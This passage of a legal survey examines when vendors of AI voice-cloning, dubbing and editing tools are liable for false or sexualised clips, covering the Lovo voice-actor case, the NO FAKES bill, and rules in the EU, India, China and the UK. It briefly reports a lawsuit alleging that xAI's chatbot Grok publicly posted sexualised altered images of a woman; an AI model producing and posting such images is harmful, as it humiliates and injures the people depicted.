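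The complaint alleges that Lovo's staff approached Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage on the freelance site Fiverr without naming the company. They paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings they said were for internal "research purposes only", and Sage $400 for what they called test scripts for radio ads. Lovo then built clones of both voices and sold them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out in 2023, when they heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded like Lehrman.

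| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York right of publicity | Survived | The law requires written consent to use a living person's voice in advertising or trade, and a clone counts |
| New York consumer protection | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it allegedly did not have |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
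| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly played part of it in promotional material |
| Copyright infringement by training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright infringement by the clones | Failed | New sounds that only imitate a recording do not infringe it |
| False endorsement | Failed | The actors' voices were the service they sold, not a sign of who supplied it |
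| Federal false advertising | Failed | A false claim about licensing does not describe the nature or quality of the product |
| Fraud | Failed | The actors showed no loss of the required kind, and a broken promise is a contract matter |

Lovo argued that New York's statute could not cover clones of living people, because legislators had added "digital replica" only to the part about the dead. Judge Oetken rejected this argument, reasoning that legislators had no need to mention replicas of the living because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can be a person's portrait. He added that a clone might be worse than older kinds of appropriation, since a small audio sample can be used to make the voice say anything, indefinitely.

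Two smaller points in the opinion matter to any vendor. New York allows only one year to sue, and Lovo had released the voices more than a year before the suit. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new recordings, each of which might restart the one-year period. The consumer-protection claim came from an ordinary line in Lovo's terms granting "full commercial rights", which exposed paying customers to lawsuits if Lovo had no right to the voice. Tushnet's blog post *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) calls the opinion "a useful map" but reserves judgment on some details.

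The ruling helps a misquoted person less than it helps a voice actor. Lovo chose, named and sold the voices itself, whereas a vendor whose user uploads a stranger's recording can argue that the user appropriated the voice. New York's law also covers only advertising and trade, and Oetken noted that it does not reach newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, a defence that Lovo had not raised. Most political clips would fall under that exception. A false endorsement claim is likewise more useful to a celebrity whose cloned voice sells a product than to someone whose cloned voice insults a colleague.

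Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the kind that liquidates a company, and Oetken paused the case on May 28, 2026, so the actors may never get a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed $245,224 in assets. Bankruptcy may be as great an obstacle as any legal doctrine for people harmed by small vendors.

### Tennessee's rule for tools

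Tennessee's ELVIS Act goes further than New York law by making a company liable for offering an algorithm, software or other tool "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. According to Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026), the law took effect in July 2024 and protects any individual, not only musicians.

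A general editor such as CapCut or Descript easily passes this test if the court looks at the whole product, because people mostly use it to cut, caption and tidy their own recordings. The result is less clear if the court treats the cloning feature as the "tool". That feature's function is to reproduce voices, so the case would depend on whether it mainly does so without authorisation. A vendor that requires the speaker's own recorded consent has good evidence that it doesn't. A free service that accepts any uploaded voice would have to rely on how its customers use it, and would probably fail the test if most of them clone strangers' voices. No court is known to have applied the clause to a general editor.

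### Negligence and defective design

A plaintiff suing for negligence would argue that the vendor owed a duty of care to people whose voices its users might imitate, and that it failed to take reasonable precautions. Vendors would answer that the user's deliberate lie caused the harm. Courts can still hold a company responsible for misuse it should have foreseen, and since the 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, voice-cloning vendors cannot credibly claim that political impersonation is unforeseeable.

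In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff usually points to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. For a voice tool, that might be a consent check or the automatic block on political figures that ElevenLabs had in place by July 2024. The obstacle is that product liability developed around injuries to people and damage to property, and harm to reputation is neither. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, but that case concerned the death of a teenager.

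Plaintiffs are now testing these theories against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* discusses the defective-design theory in connection with a suit that the commentator Ashley St. Clair filed in New York in January 2026. A separate class action in California, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), accuses the company of humiliating women by digitally undressing them. KQED reported that one plaintiff in the class litigation said Grok had publicly posted at least six altered images of her within two days. xAI also runs X, where the images appeared, so these plaintiffs don't face the gap between making and publishing an image that protects the maker of a separate editing app.

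So far the judges have mostly ruled on where the cases should be heard. In late September 2026 a California judge refused to pause a class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. But in a New York suit over nude images, a judge refused in July to delay a transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

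Minnesota has banned one type of tool outright instead of relying on negligence law. Since August 1, 2026, apps that let users create sexualised images of people without their consent have faced fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). In September, Judge Donovan Frank declined to block the law even though the US Justice Department supported Musk, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The case suggests that states can regulate toolmakers directly, at least for now. It offers little guidance on false speech, where a ban would also cover parody and political criticism.

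### The Federal Trade Commission's unfinished proposal

In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. At the same time, it proposed extending the rule to protect individuals and to cover suppliers who know or have reason to know that customers will use their product for unlawful impersonation. The agency gave AI platforms that create images, video or text as an example of such suppliers. The rule took effect that April without either addition, and no final version of the proposal is known.

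If Paul Carpenter made his earlier Lindsey Graham imitation on the same account as the Biden clip, an investigator applying the proposal's "reason to know" standard could have asked why the Graham imitation had not alerted the vendor. A test of actual knowledge is more lenient toward a company that never looks at its accounts. Without the proposal, the FTC can still pursue a vendor for its own deceptions, such as advertising a consent check that does not work.

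### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would settle much of this. Lawmakers circulated a draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The latest version, S. 4591, dates from May 20, 2026. Announcing it, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said that AI should "not give scammers and online predators a free pass" to exploit people's voices.

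The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 18 (Donaldson, 2026; Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). On September 30, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, alone blocked it on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). No later vote is known, so the bill is not law.

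The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that individual. It must appear in a recording in which the person did not perform, or in one altered in a way that materially changes the "fundamental character" of what they did.

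The bill treats tools far more gently than the clips they make. A vendor would be liable for its product in only three situations:

- The company designed it primarily to replicate a "specifically identified" individual without authorisation.
- It has little other commercial use.
- The company, or somebody working with it, markets it for that purpose.

A voice cloner that works on anybody would normally fall outside all three categories, but an app sold as a generator of one singer's voice would not. If a product falls outside them, its vendor has an express safe harbour for what users make with it. Otherwise, the vendor is liable only if it knows, or wilfully avoids knowing, that the product is of the prohibited kind.

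Hosts get a system of notice and removal. Once a platform receives a valid notice, it must take the clip down as soon as is technically and practically feasible, and platforms built on user uploads must also remove later uploads that match its digital fingerprint. Otherwise they have no duty to monitor. The injured person could recover actual damages plus the defendant's profits, or the following sums if they are larger:

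| Defendant | Sum for an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

Under the bill, a company that is not an online service would be liable for $25,000 for each prohibited tool, and courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Labelling a clip as AI-generated would be no defence, so the notice on the Ossoff video would not have protected its publisher. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so Section 230 immunity would not apply to claims under it.

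Under the bill, a right holder could ask a court clerk, without going before a judge, for a subpoena ordering an online service to identify the person behind a clip. But the bill's definition of an online service mainly covers sites that give the public access to users' uploads. An editing app would qualify only if it had registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. The subpoena clause would not cover an unregistered app, even if that app held the only account record that could identify the person.

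The bill would preserve state digital-replica claims that existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's and New York's laws would survive, and so would state statutes on election-related replicas. The bill would therefore replace less of the patchwork of state laws than Fenwick expects.

### The argument over satire

Free-speech advocates object that such a law would suppress satire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued this about the 2025 version, saying that automated filters cannot recognise a joke. The bill does exempt replicas used in news, in documentaries and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". Anyone who sends a notice must state in good faith that no exemption applies, and a knowing misrepresentation would cost at least $25,000. The 2026 version also lets the person who posted the clip contest its removal.

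The exemptions are broad. A documentary loses its protection if the replica gives the false impression of an authentic recording, but satire has no such condition, so a convincing parody could still qualify. The procedure for contesting a removal is more open to objection. The poster must sign in person before a notary, supply an address and other contact details, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host then waits at least 14 days before restoring the clip. A satirical video removed two weeks before an election would therefore stay down until the vote, even if a court later found it exempt. A platform that ignores a notice takes a legal risk, because courts have not yet interpreted the term "bona fide" in this setting.

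### Applying the law to the councillor's clip

Suppose that the councillor in the invented example sits in an American town and sues the vendor.

In the altered-subtitle case, the user typed, "I'll vote for the sale whatever residents say," and the app stored it and laid it over the picture. Section 230 should defeat a defamation claim against the vendor, because the user supplied the false words and the app did nothing to make them false. The publicity claim is no stronger, because the voice and face are genuine. The NO FAKES Act would not help, because a line of text is not a computer-generated voice or likeness. The councillor could sue the user, who knew the caption was false, but would have to persuade a jury that it harmed their reputation.

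If the app had invented the same caption, the vendor would probably lose Section 230 immunity. The councillor would probably still lose, because an elected official must prove that the vendor knew the caption was false or was reckless about its truth, and a recognition error involves neither. A resident misquoted in the same way at the same meeting would have a better claim against the vendor, because a private person needs to prove only negligence.

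The cloned sentence, "The builder has been generous to me", suggests a bribe, which makes it plainly defamatory. The vendor's system produced the voice and redrew the mouth, so its claim to Section 230 protection is much weaker than it was for the subtitle. But the user published the clip, and the vendor knew nothing about the meeting. The councillor would find it nearly impossible to prove actual malice unless the vendor had kept serving the clip after the councillor complained.

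A claim under New York's publicity law would probably fail as well, because the clip advertises nothing and concerns a public issue. In Tennessee, the councillor could argue that the cloning feature is itself an unlawful tool, but would have a fair chance only if the vendor ran no meaningful consent check. A negligence claim is possible in every state but has not been shown to succeed in any of them.

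Under the NO FAKES bill, the clip would be a digital replica. The user might argue that a single sentence falls under the bill's exemption for "fleeting" uses, but that sentence is the purpose of the edit. The user would owe at least $5,000, and the host platform would have to remove the clip after a valid notice. The vendor of a general editor would not be liable for supplying the tool. If the vendor also hosted the clip on a public sharing page, it would have to take the page down promptly once it actually knew about the clip.

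## Vendor duties in the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and China

In the United States, the law mostly applies after the harm, when a court decides whether the injured person can sue the vendor. The European Union, India and China also require vendors to build certain features into a product before anyone uses it. The United Kingdom is closer to the United States and has few rules written for editing tools. A vendor that sells in all these places needs to know whether each law covers it, what it must do in advance, what it must do after a complaint, and what it could lose.

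### The EU: who marks and who discloses

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for synthetic media between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. The provider must mark the output in a form that software can read, and the deployer must tell the audience when a clip is a deepfake. The vendor of a dubbing or voice-cloning app is normally the provider, and its business customers are deployers.

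The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* give the fullest explanation of these duties. The Commission published them on July 20, 2026, thirteen days before the article took effect. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them.

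The Commission counts a company as a provider whether or not it charges for its product and wherever it is based, so the duties reach an American vendor with European customers. A company that modifies another firm's generative system and releases the result under its own name also becomes a provider. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises companies to check whether rebranding someone else's system also makes them providers. Open-source systems are not exempt, but developers who publish only a component, such as a bare model, fall outside the article. A free voice-cloning website has the same marking duty as ElevenLabs, while the developer of the model behind it may have none.

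### What the EU requires of a vendor in advance

The Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that a vendor must mark. It exempts routine editing, transcripts and text translations. Under the article, a vendor that uses a hidden mark must also give people who may come across the clip a way to detect the mark, with a result they can understand.

The marking and detection must work reliably on the vendor's own output, survive ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, and work with other companies' systems. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires this only as far as it is technically feasible. The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a small vendor cannot cite its own lack of engineers as a reason not to comply. It can argue that a technique costs too much for what it achieves, and it may use a mark built in by its model supplier if it can show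 that the mark complies.

ElevenLabs' own detector missed the phone recording of the Biden robocall until Pindrop had cleaned it, which shows why the requirement to survive alteration matters. Vendors now have to design for that kind of damage to a recording, as far as established techniques allow.

The Commission intends the EU mark to show how a clip was made, not who made it, and for data-protection reasons it tells vendors not to process information about the creator for this purpose. The mark can therefore support a finding that a clip is synthetic, but it does not help anyone trace the clip to an account.

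Vendors can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged adequate. Reed Smith counted around 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Vendors that do not sign should compare their measures with the code's and can expect more requests for information. Reed Smith warns that signing the code and then falling short is worse than not signing, since some of the code's commitments go well beyond the article's wording.

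### Who has to tell the audience

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and the speaker's consent makes no difference, as Reed Smith points out. A company that clones its chief executive's voice with permission may therefore still have to label the recording.

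The deployer must make the disclosure visible or audible no later than the moment a person first encounters the clip. A deployer cannot rely on the vendor's hidden mark, because viewers would need software to find it. The Commission also rejects notices that people can easily miss, so the very small print on the Ossoff video would probably fail if the rule applied to it. For satire and fiction, a lighter rule lets the deployer disclose without spoiling the work, but only if viewers can plainly see what kind of work it is. If a clip is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies.

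The largest gap is for private users. The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity from deployer duties. The European Commission's example is an individual who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such activity counts as a professional. Host platforms that only distribute a clip are not deployers, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. When a private person posts a false clip, the Act therefore requires only the vendor's invisible mark, and nobody has a duty under the Act to show that mark to viewers.

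Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't cover clips altered without AI, such as the BBC's manual edit of Trump's speech. The Digital Services Act (DSA) partly fills this gap for very large platforms. It requires them to assess and reduce risks to public debate, and the measures they may use include prominent labels on deceptive media, whether or not it was made with AI.

In commercial dealings, customers pass some of the deployer's burden back to the vendor. Reed Smith reports that customers already ask suppliers about labelling functions and whether files keep their marks, and increasingly expect an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses. Users of consumer apps don't have this bargaining power.

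### Dates and fines

| Duty under Article 50 | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Deployers disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Providers mark output from systems launched on or after August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Providers mark output from systems launched earlier | December 2, 2026 |

Most of the tools in the documented cases were on sale before August 2026, so the marking duty began to apply to them only in December. Vendors do not have to mark output generated before August 2. There is no enforcement record yet, so it is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret the duty.

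A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, enforce the article together with the Commission's AI Office, which handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

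Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities. But Article 50 does not require the vendor to act on a particular clip after a complaint. If the file carries a working mark, the vendor has complied, even if the words are false. The European Commission notes that compliance does not make a clip lawful, and that rules on defamation, privacy or a person's right to their voice may still apply.

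Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so whoever decides to build a clone from it needs a lawful basis. Reed Smith finds that scrutiny of synthetic media currently comes mainly from data-protection and consumer authorities.

### The ban on intimate images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

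The ban covers a system built for that purpose. It also covers a general tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the vendor lacks reasonable safeguards. The legislators' examples of safeguards include prompt and output filters, refusals, detection of abusive accounts and a reporting channel. The vendor must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. A tool intended for intimate material needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

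According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms.

The ban covers audio, so a vendor whose voice-cloning tool can produce sexually explicit recordings in a real person's voice must try to prevent them. If the cloned voice instead confesses to taking a bribe, the AI Act only requires the vendor to mark the file.

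The legislators defended the ban as a narrow limit on free expression, confined to realistic sexual depictions without consent. A ban on false speech would be much harder to confine, because the same cloning feature can produce a fraud, a parody or a translated lecture, and software cannot tell them apart by the voice alone. That is a reason to keep the tool legal, but it does not justify freeing vendors from any duty to respond when people report false recordings of themselves.

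### When a cloud editor counts as a host in the EU

The DSA imposes part of that missing duty, but only on vendors that qualify as hosts. It defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A vendor that keeps projects on its own servers is therefore a host, at least for the files that people upload, while a vendor whose editor runs entirely on the user's phone is not, because it stores nothing for the user. The DSA's preamble lists cloud computing and file storage as examples of hosting.

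A host has a safe harbour for illegal content if it does not know about the content, or removes it quickly once it does. It has no general duty to monitor what it stores, but it must let anyone report illegal content electronically, decide on each report with care, and give the affected user reasons for any restriction. The European Commission tells hosts to judge a reported clip by the law that applies to its content, whether or not the clip carries an AI label.

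It is less certain that the safe harbour covers the cloned sentence itself, for much the same reason that Section 230 may not. The preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself, as well as services whose active role gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. A vendor would reply that the processing is automatic and none of its staff saw the script. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the point for generative tools.

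If the vendor also runs a public gallery or sharing page, it is probably an "online platform" under the EU's Digital Services Act, unless sharing is only a minor side feature. Online platforms must have an internal appeals process and prioritise reports from officially recognised flaggers, although the smallest companies are exempt from most of these extra duties. Fines under the Act can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

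A complaint to a cloud editor can therefore lead it to delete the stored project, but the editor cannot remove copies that the user has already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

### India's duty to prevent

India amended its Information Technology Rules, effective February 20, 2026, to cover toolmakers directly. The duties apply to an intermediary that offers a "computer resource" that may enable people to create or alter synthetic media. The rules define such media as audio or visual material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take as genuine.

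India defines an intermediary broadly, to include anyone who stores or transmits an electronic record for somebody else or provides any service connected with that record. An online editor easily fits this definition, though a vendor whose program runs offline could argue that it is not an intermediary. Because India regulates the vendor as an intermediary, the vendor has duties regardless of who authored the words, which avoids the American argument over authorship.

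The vendor's first duty is to use reasonable and appropriate technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful material. The rules' examples include sexual material, false documents, and media that deceptively misrepresents a real person's voice, conduct or statements. That last category is very close to misattributed speech, and the EU's Article 50 has no equivalent.

No filter can fully meet this duty, because a program cannot determine from a typed sentence whether the speaker ever said it. The vendor can instead check whether the speaker agreed to the use of their voice, or whether the voice belongs to a well-known politician. The word "reasonable" allows for such substitute checks, and Indian courts will have to decide how far vendors can rely on them.

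For synthetic media that is lawful, the vendor must do two things:

- **Label it.** A video needs a notice that viewers can easily see, and an audio file needs a spoken disclosure at the start. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label should fill at least a tenth of the picture or of the opening of a recording.
- **Make it identifiable.** The vendor must embed permanent metadata or another provenance mark, as far as technically feasible. This must include a unique identifier that points to the tool that made the file.

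The vendor must not let anyone remove either of them. The identifier leads an investigator to the vendor, so it would have helped in the cases where nobody established which company's software was responsible. The rules do not require the identifier to name the user.

Once a court or the government orders removal, an intermediary has three hours to comply. If an individual complains that content sexually exposes or impersonates them, the limit is two hours. An intermediary that fails in its duties risks losing its safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which would leave it open to ordinary civil and criminal claims over its users' content. The rules set no separate scale of fines for synthetic media.

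WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, objects that the burden still falls on host platforms. The rules partly support this objection. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a clip is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer and display a label. They also face the short removal deadlines most often, because the public copies are on their sites. If a clip comes from a foreign or open-source tool that embeds no marker, the platform must work out for itself whether the clip is synthetic.

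The objection is weaker as a description of the vendor's legal position. On paper, a voice-cloning company has a heavier duty in India than in the EU, because it must try to stop deceptive clips as well as mark them. Whether this shifts the burden in practice depends on whether the Indian government acts against a toolmaker, and no such case appears to be public.

### China's identity checks and consent prompts

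China has regulated these tools the longest. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 10, 2023, cover services in mainland China that generate or edit text, voices, faces or video. They apply to the company that offers the service and, for some duties, to the company that supplies the underlying technology, so a Chinese vendor that licenses another firm's model shares some responsibility with its supplier.

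The vendor must verify its users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not offer publishing functions to unverified users. It must review user inputs and system outputs, by software or by hand. Tools that edit faces or voices also need a security assessment.

Under Article 14 of the provisions, the vendor must prompt users to inform the person whose voice or face they want to change and obtain that person's "separate consent", which means consent to this particular use and not a general acceptance of terms. The article does not require the vendor to contact the person or check whether they consented. If a user clicks past the prompt, the user has broken the rule, but the vendor may still have complied. HeyGen's verified consent is a stronger check than the article requires.

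On September 1, 2025, China added measures on labelling, which require two kinds of mark:

- **A label that people can notice.** This can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound in an audio file, or a notice on the opening frame of a video.
- **A label in the file's metadata.** This records that the content is synthetic, the name or code of the service and a reference number for the content.

China's labelling measures let a vendor provide a file without the noticeable label if the user asks for it, the vendor's terms make the user responsible for labelling, and the vendor keeps a record of the request. Host platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers whether a clip is confirmed, possible or suspected synthetic content. The measures also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so.

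A vendor that finds illegal or harmful content must keep a record, report it to the authorities and act against the account, with measures ranging from a warning to closure. If someone has used the tool to spread false information, the vendor must also help refute it. No other regime here gives the vendor a role in correcting the record, which is usually what a misquoted person wants most.

The identity check that would help a councillor trace an impersonator would also help the police trace a critic. Officials have wide power to decide what counts as false or harmful, and a satirist cannot stay anonymous to a service that has their phone number.

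The provisions refer to other laws for penalties. Regulators can also order a risky service to suspend new registrations or other functions, which may hurt a growing company more than a fine. People can sue as well, and in April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor whose recordings were used without permission to make a commercial text-to-speech voice. The facts resemble the allegations against Lovo in New York, but the Chinese claim relied on a personality right in the voice rather than a law about advertising.

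### The United Kingdom's older rules

The UK has not enacted an equivalent of Article 50, so a vendor with only British customers has no general duty to mark its tool's output. The law most likely to apply is the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services where users can encounter each other's content. A tool that returns a finished file only to the person who made it is not a "user-to-user service". Adding a public gallery would make it one, and shared projects might too, although the Act exempts some internal business tools.

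A vendor covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess the risk of illegal content on its service and remove such content swiftly once aware of it. The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million and 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue. Illegal content means content that amounts to a criminal offence. Defamation is a civil matter, so a false quotation does not qualify merely because it damages someone's reputation.

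Misattributed speech may fall under the false communications offence in the UK's Online Safety Act. A person commits this offence by sending a message they know to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Intent to mislead voters would not be enough by itself. Fraud is easier to bring within the Act, so the Act addresses cloned voices that ask for money more than those that express opinions.

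A vendor's position in defamation depends on whether it is the author, editor or publisher of the statement. In England and Wales, section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 lets a court hear a claim against anyone else only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those three. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives others a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory statement. Those others include people who only process a recording or supply the equipment that makes a statement available, and many vendors would describe themselves this way.

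When a user types the words, the user is the obvious author, but a hallucinated caption has no human author. English courts do not appear to have decided whether the vendor counts as its author. The question matters more in England than in the United States because an English claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless or malicious, and a defendant who says the words are true must prove it. The claimant must still show serious harm to their reputation.

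Once the councillor has written to say that a stored clip is false, the vendor will struggle to claim that it had no reason to believe this. The section 10 barrier also does not apply if the user is anonymous and out of reach, so a vendor that cannot identify its users is more exposed to a claim.

English law gives people no general right to control the use of their voice or image. Celebrities sometimes sue for "passing off", claiming that a trader misled customers into believing the celebrity endorsed a product. Rihanna won such a claim against Topshop over a T-shirt in 2015. The claim is little use to people who do not endorse products, such as a teacher or councillor. Data-protection law, which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU, covers voice recordings but not the harm that a falsely attributed statement does to someone's reputation.

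The government's 2026 consultation on digital replicas concerns whether people need stronger control over copies of their voice and likeness. It does not appear to have led to a new right so far, so vendors should not plan as though one exists.

### The regimes compared

| | Is the vendor covered? | Before anyone misuses the tool | After a complaint | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Yes, as the provider; also as a host if it stores users' files | Mark output and offer a way to detect the mark | No duty under Article 50; a host must assess the report | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; up to 6 percent under the DSA |
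| **UK** | Only if users can encounter each other's content | Assess the risk of illegal content | Remove criminal content swiftly; defamation defences weaken | 10 percent of revenue or £18 million; defamation claims |
| **India** | Yes, if it is an intermediary offering the tool | Take reasonable steps to prevent deceptive clips; label the rest and add an identifier | Remove within three hours of an order, or two for impersonation complaints | Loss of safe harbour |
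| **China** | Yes, often with its technology supplier | Verify users, prompt for consent, review content, label | Act on the account, report, help to refute false information | Suspension of services; penalties under other laws; civil claims |
| **United States** | Unsettled, and different in each state | No general federal duty | No general federal duty for false speech | Lawsuits under state law |

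Suppose the councillor's town is in each of these places in turn, and a user has posted the clip with the cloned sentence "The builder has been generous to me."

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the vendor to mark the file as AI-generated. If it did, the councillor's complaint to a regulator will fail. The user had to label the clip if they made it for a rival's campaign, but not if they are a resident acting on a personal grudge. If the project is still on the vendor's servers, the councillor can report it to the vendor as illegal content, but has to report the copy voters are watching separately to the platform that hosts it.

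In India, the vendor faces more legal risk because the clip deceptively attributes a statement to a real person. The dispute would be over whether its preventive measures were reasonable. A vendor that accepted council recordings from a stranger without checking for consent would have a weak case even if it labelled the clip, because labels are for lawful clips. If the councillor complains of impersonation, the vendor has two hours to remove any copy it hosts.

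A Chinese vendor should know who the user is, have prompted the user to get the councillor's consent, and have labelled the clip. It could satisfy the consent rule even though the user ignored the prompt. But once it learned of the clip, it would have to act against the account and report the clip. The councillor would probably reach the right person soonest in China, if the authorities wanted to help.

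In England, the councillor would normally have to sue the user, who wrote the sentence. The vendor becomes a realistic defendant mainly if nobody can find the user, or if it keeps the clip available after a complaint. The Online Safety Act would apply to the vendor only if its service let other users see the clip, and the councillor would still have to show that the clip amounts to a crime.

In most American states, the vendor of a general editing app would probably owe the councillor nothing for that sentence.

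## How much care to ask of a vendor

In the EU and most American states, a vendor can obey the law and still help someone fake a councillor's confession, so anyone who writes or judges a vendor's policy needs a further standard. Campaigners, scholars and unions have argued for four, and they disagree mainly about how closely a voice cloner resembles a word processor.

### Four answers

Under the most lenient standard, only the user is responsible, because the person who types a false sentence is its author and the software company, like a camera maker, only supplies the tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took this view when it opposed an earlier bill on AI likenesses, arguing that "we don't hold Adobe liable when someone uses Photoshop" to deceive. It said that victims can already sue the liar for defamation or misuse of their identity, and that a company that fears lawsuits over its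 users' speech will block lawful speech to be safe.

This view puts the blame on the one person who knew the sentence was false. But it leaves the victim without a remedy if nobody can find that person, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for a hallucinated caption, where nobody lied. The Photoshop comparison is also weaker for voice cloning, because the user only types a sentence and the vendor's system imitates the voice.

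A second answer is that the vendor owes reasonable care. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) give the fullest recent defence of this view in *Deepfake Liability*. They argue that suing users fails because victims can rarely identify them and users can seldom pay, while Section 230 protects the platforms. They add that the companies developing the tools profit from them, know about the harm and are "in the best position to make critical changes". Under their proposal, a tool without basic safeguards would be a defectively designed product, so a company could avoid liability by building the safeguards in.

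Their case is about sexual deepfakes. They concede that product liability may not reach political deepfakes, and expect those to decline only as a side effect of safeguards against sexual ones. They also treat Section 230 as no obstacle to suing toolmakers, though courts have not settled that question. For misattributed speech, they offer a good reason to expect care from vendors but no ready legal claim. *Deepfake Torts* (Kadri and West, 2025) also considers liability for those who enable deepfakes, and concludes that tort law needs additional regulation alongside it.

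Some regulators and insurers already expect care. In February 2026, more than 60 data-protection authorities called on developers to prevent misuse proactively, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, though they were again concerned with intimate images. Snape (2025) reports in *Insurers sound the alarm on AI voice cloning's growing liability risks* that insurers now ask companies that use cloned voices whether they have written consent and what safeguards they run.

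The strictest answer would make a vendor liable for any unauthorised replica its tool produces, however careful the vendor had been. The moral case comes from Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, who said that taking a person's voice and likeness "is theft and there must be recourse". If a voice is property, good intentions don't excuse taking it, just as a shop that unknowingly sells a stolen bicycle has no right to keep the money. A vendor can also spread a loss across its subscribers, but a teacher cannot.

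But the union's preferred law, the NO FAKES bill, stops short of this by exempting general tools. That exemption may help explain why the bill's backers include major technology firms (S&P Global, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's office cites the faked recording of the Baltimore County principal as a reason to pass the bill. It would let him sue whoever published the clip, but not the maker of a general voice cloner. Full strict liability would make a vendor pay even when a user had forged a consent recording well enough to fool anybody. A vendor facing that risk might well withdraw the feature.

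WITNESS, the human-rights organisation, proposes that responsibility be shared along the chain. In WITNESS's *UK Communications Committee inquiry into large language models* (2023), it argued that "All actors across the AI pipeline have a duty to insert safeguards", and listed model developers, companies that sell tools, people who make synthetic media and those who distribute it. Two years later WITNESS (2025) told the UK Parliament that liability should attach at three stages:

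- design, when developers ignore foreseeable harms
- deployment, when companies release a system without adequate safeguards
- distribution, when platforms fail to act on evidence of misuse

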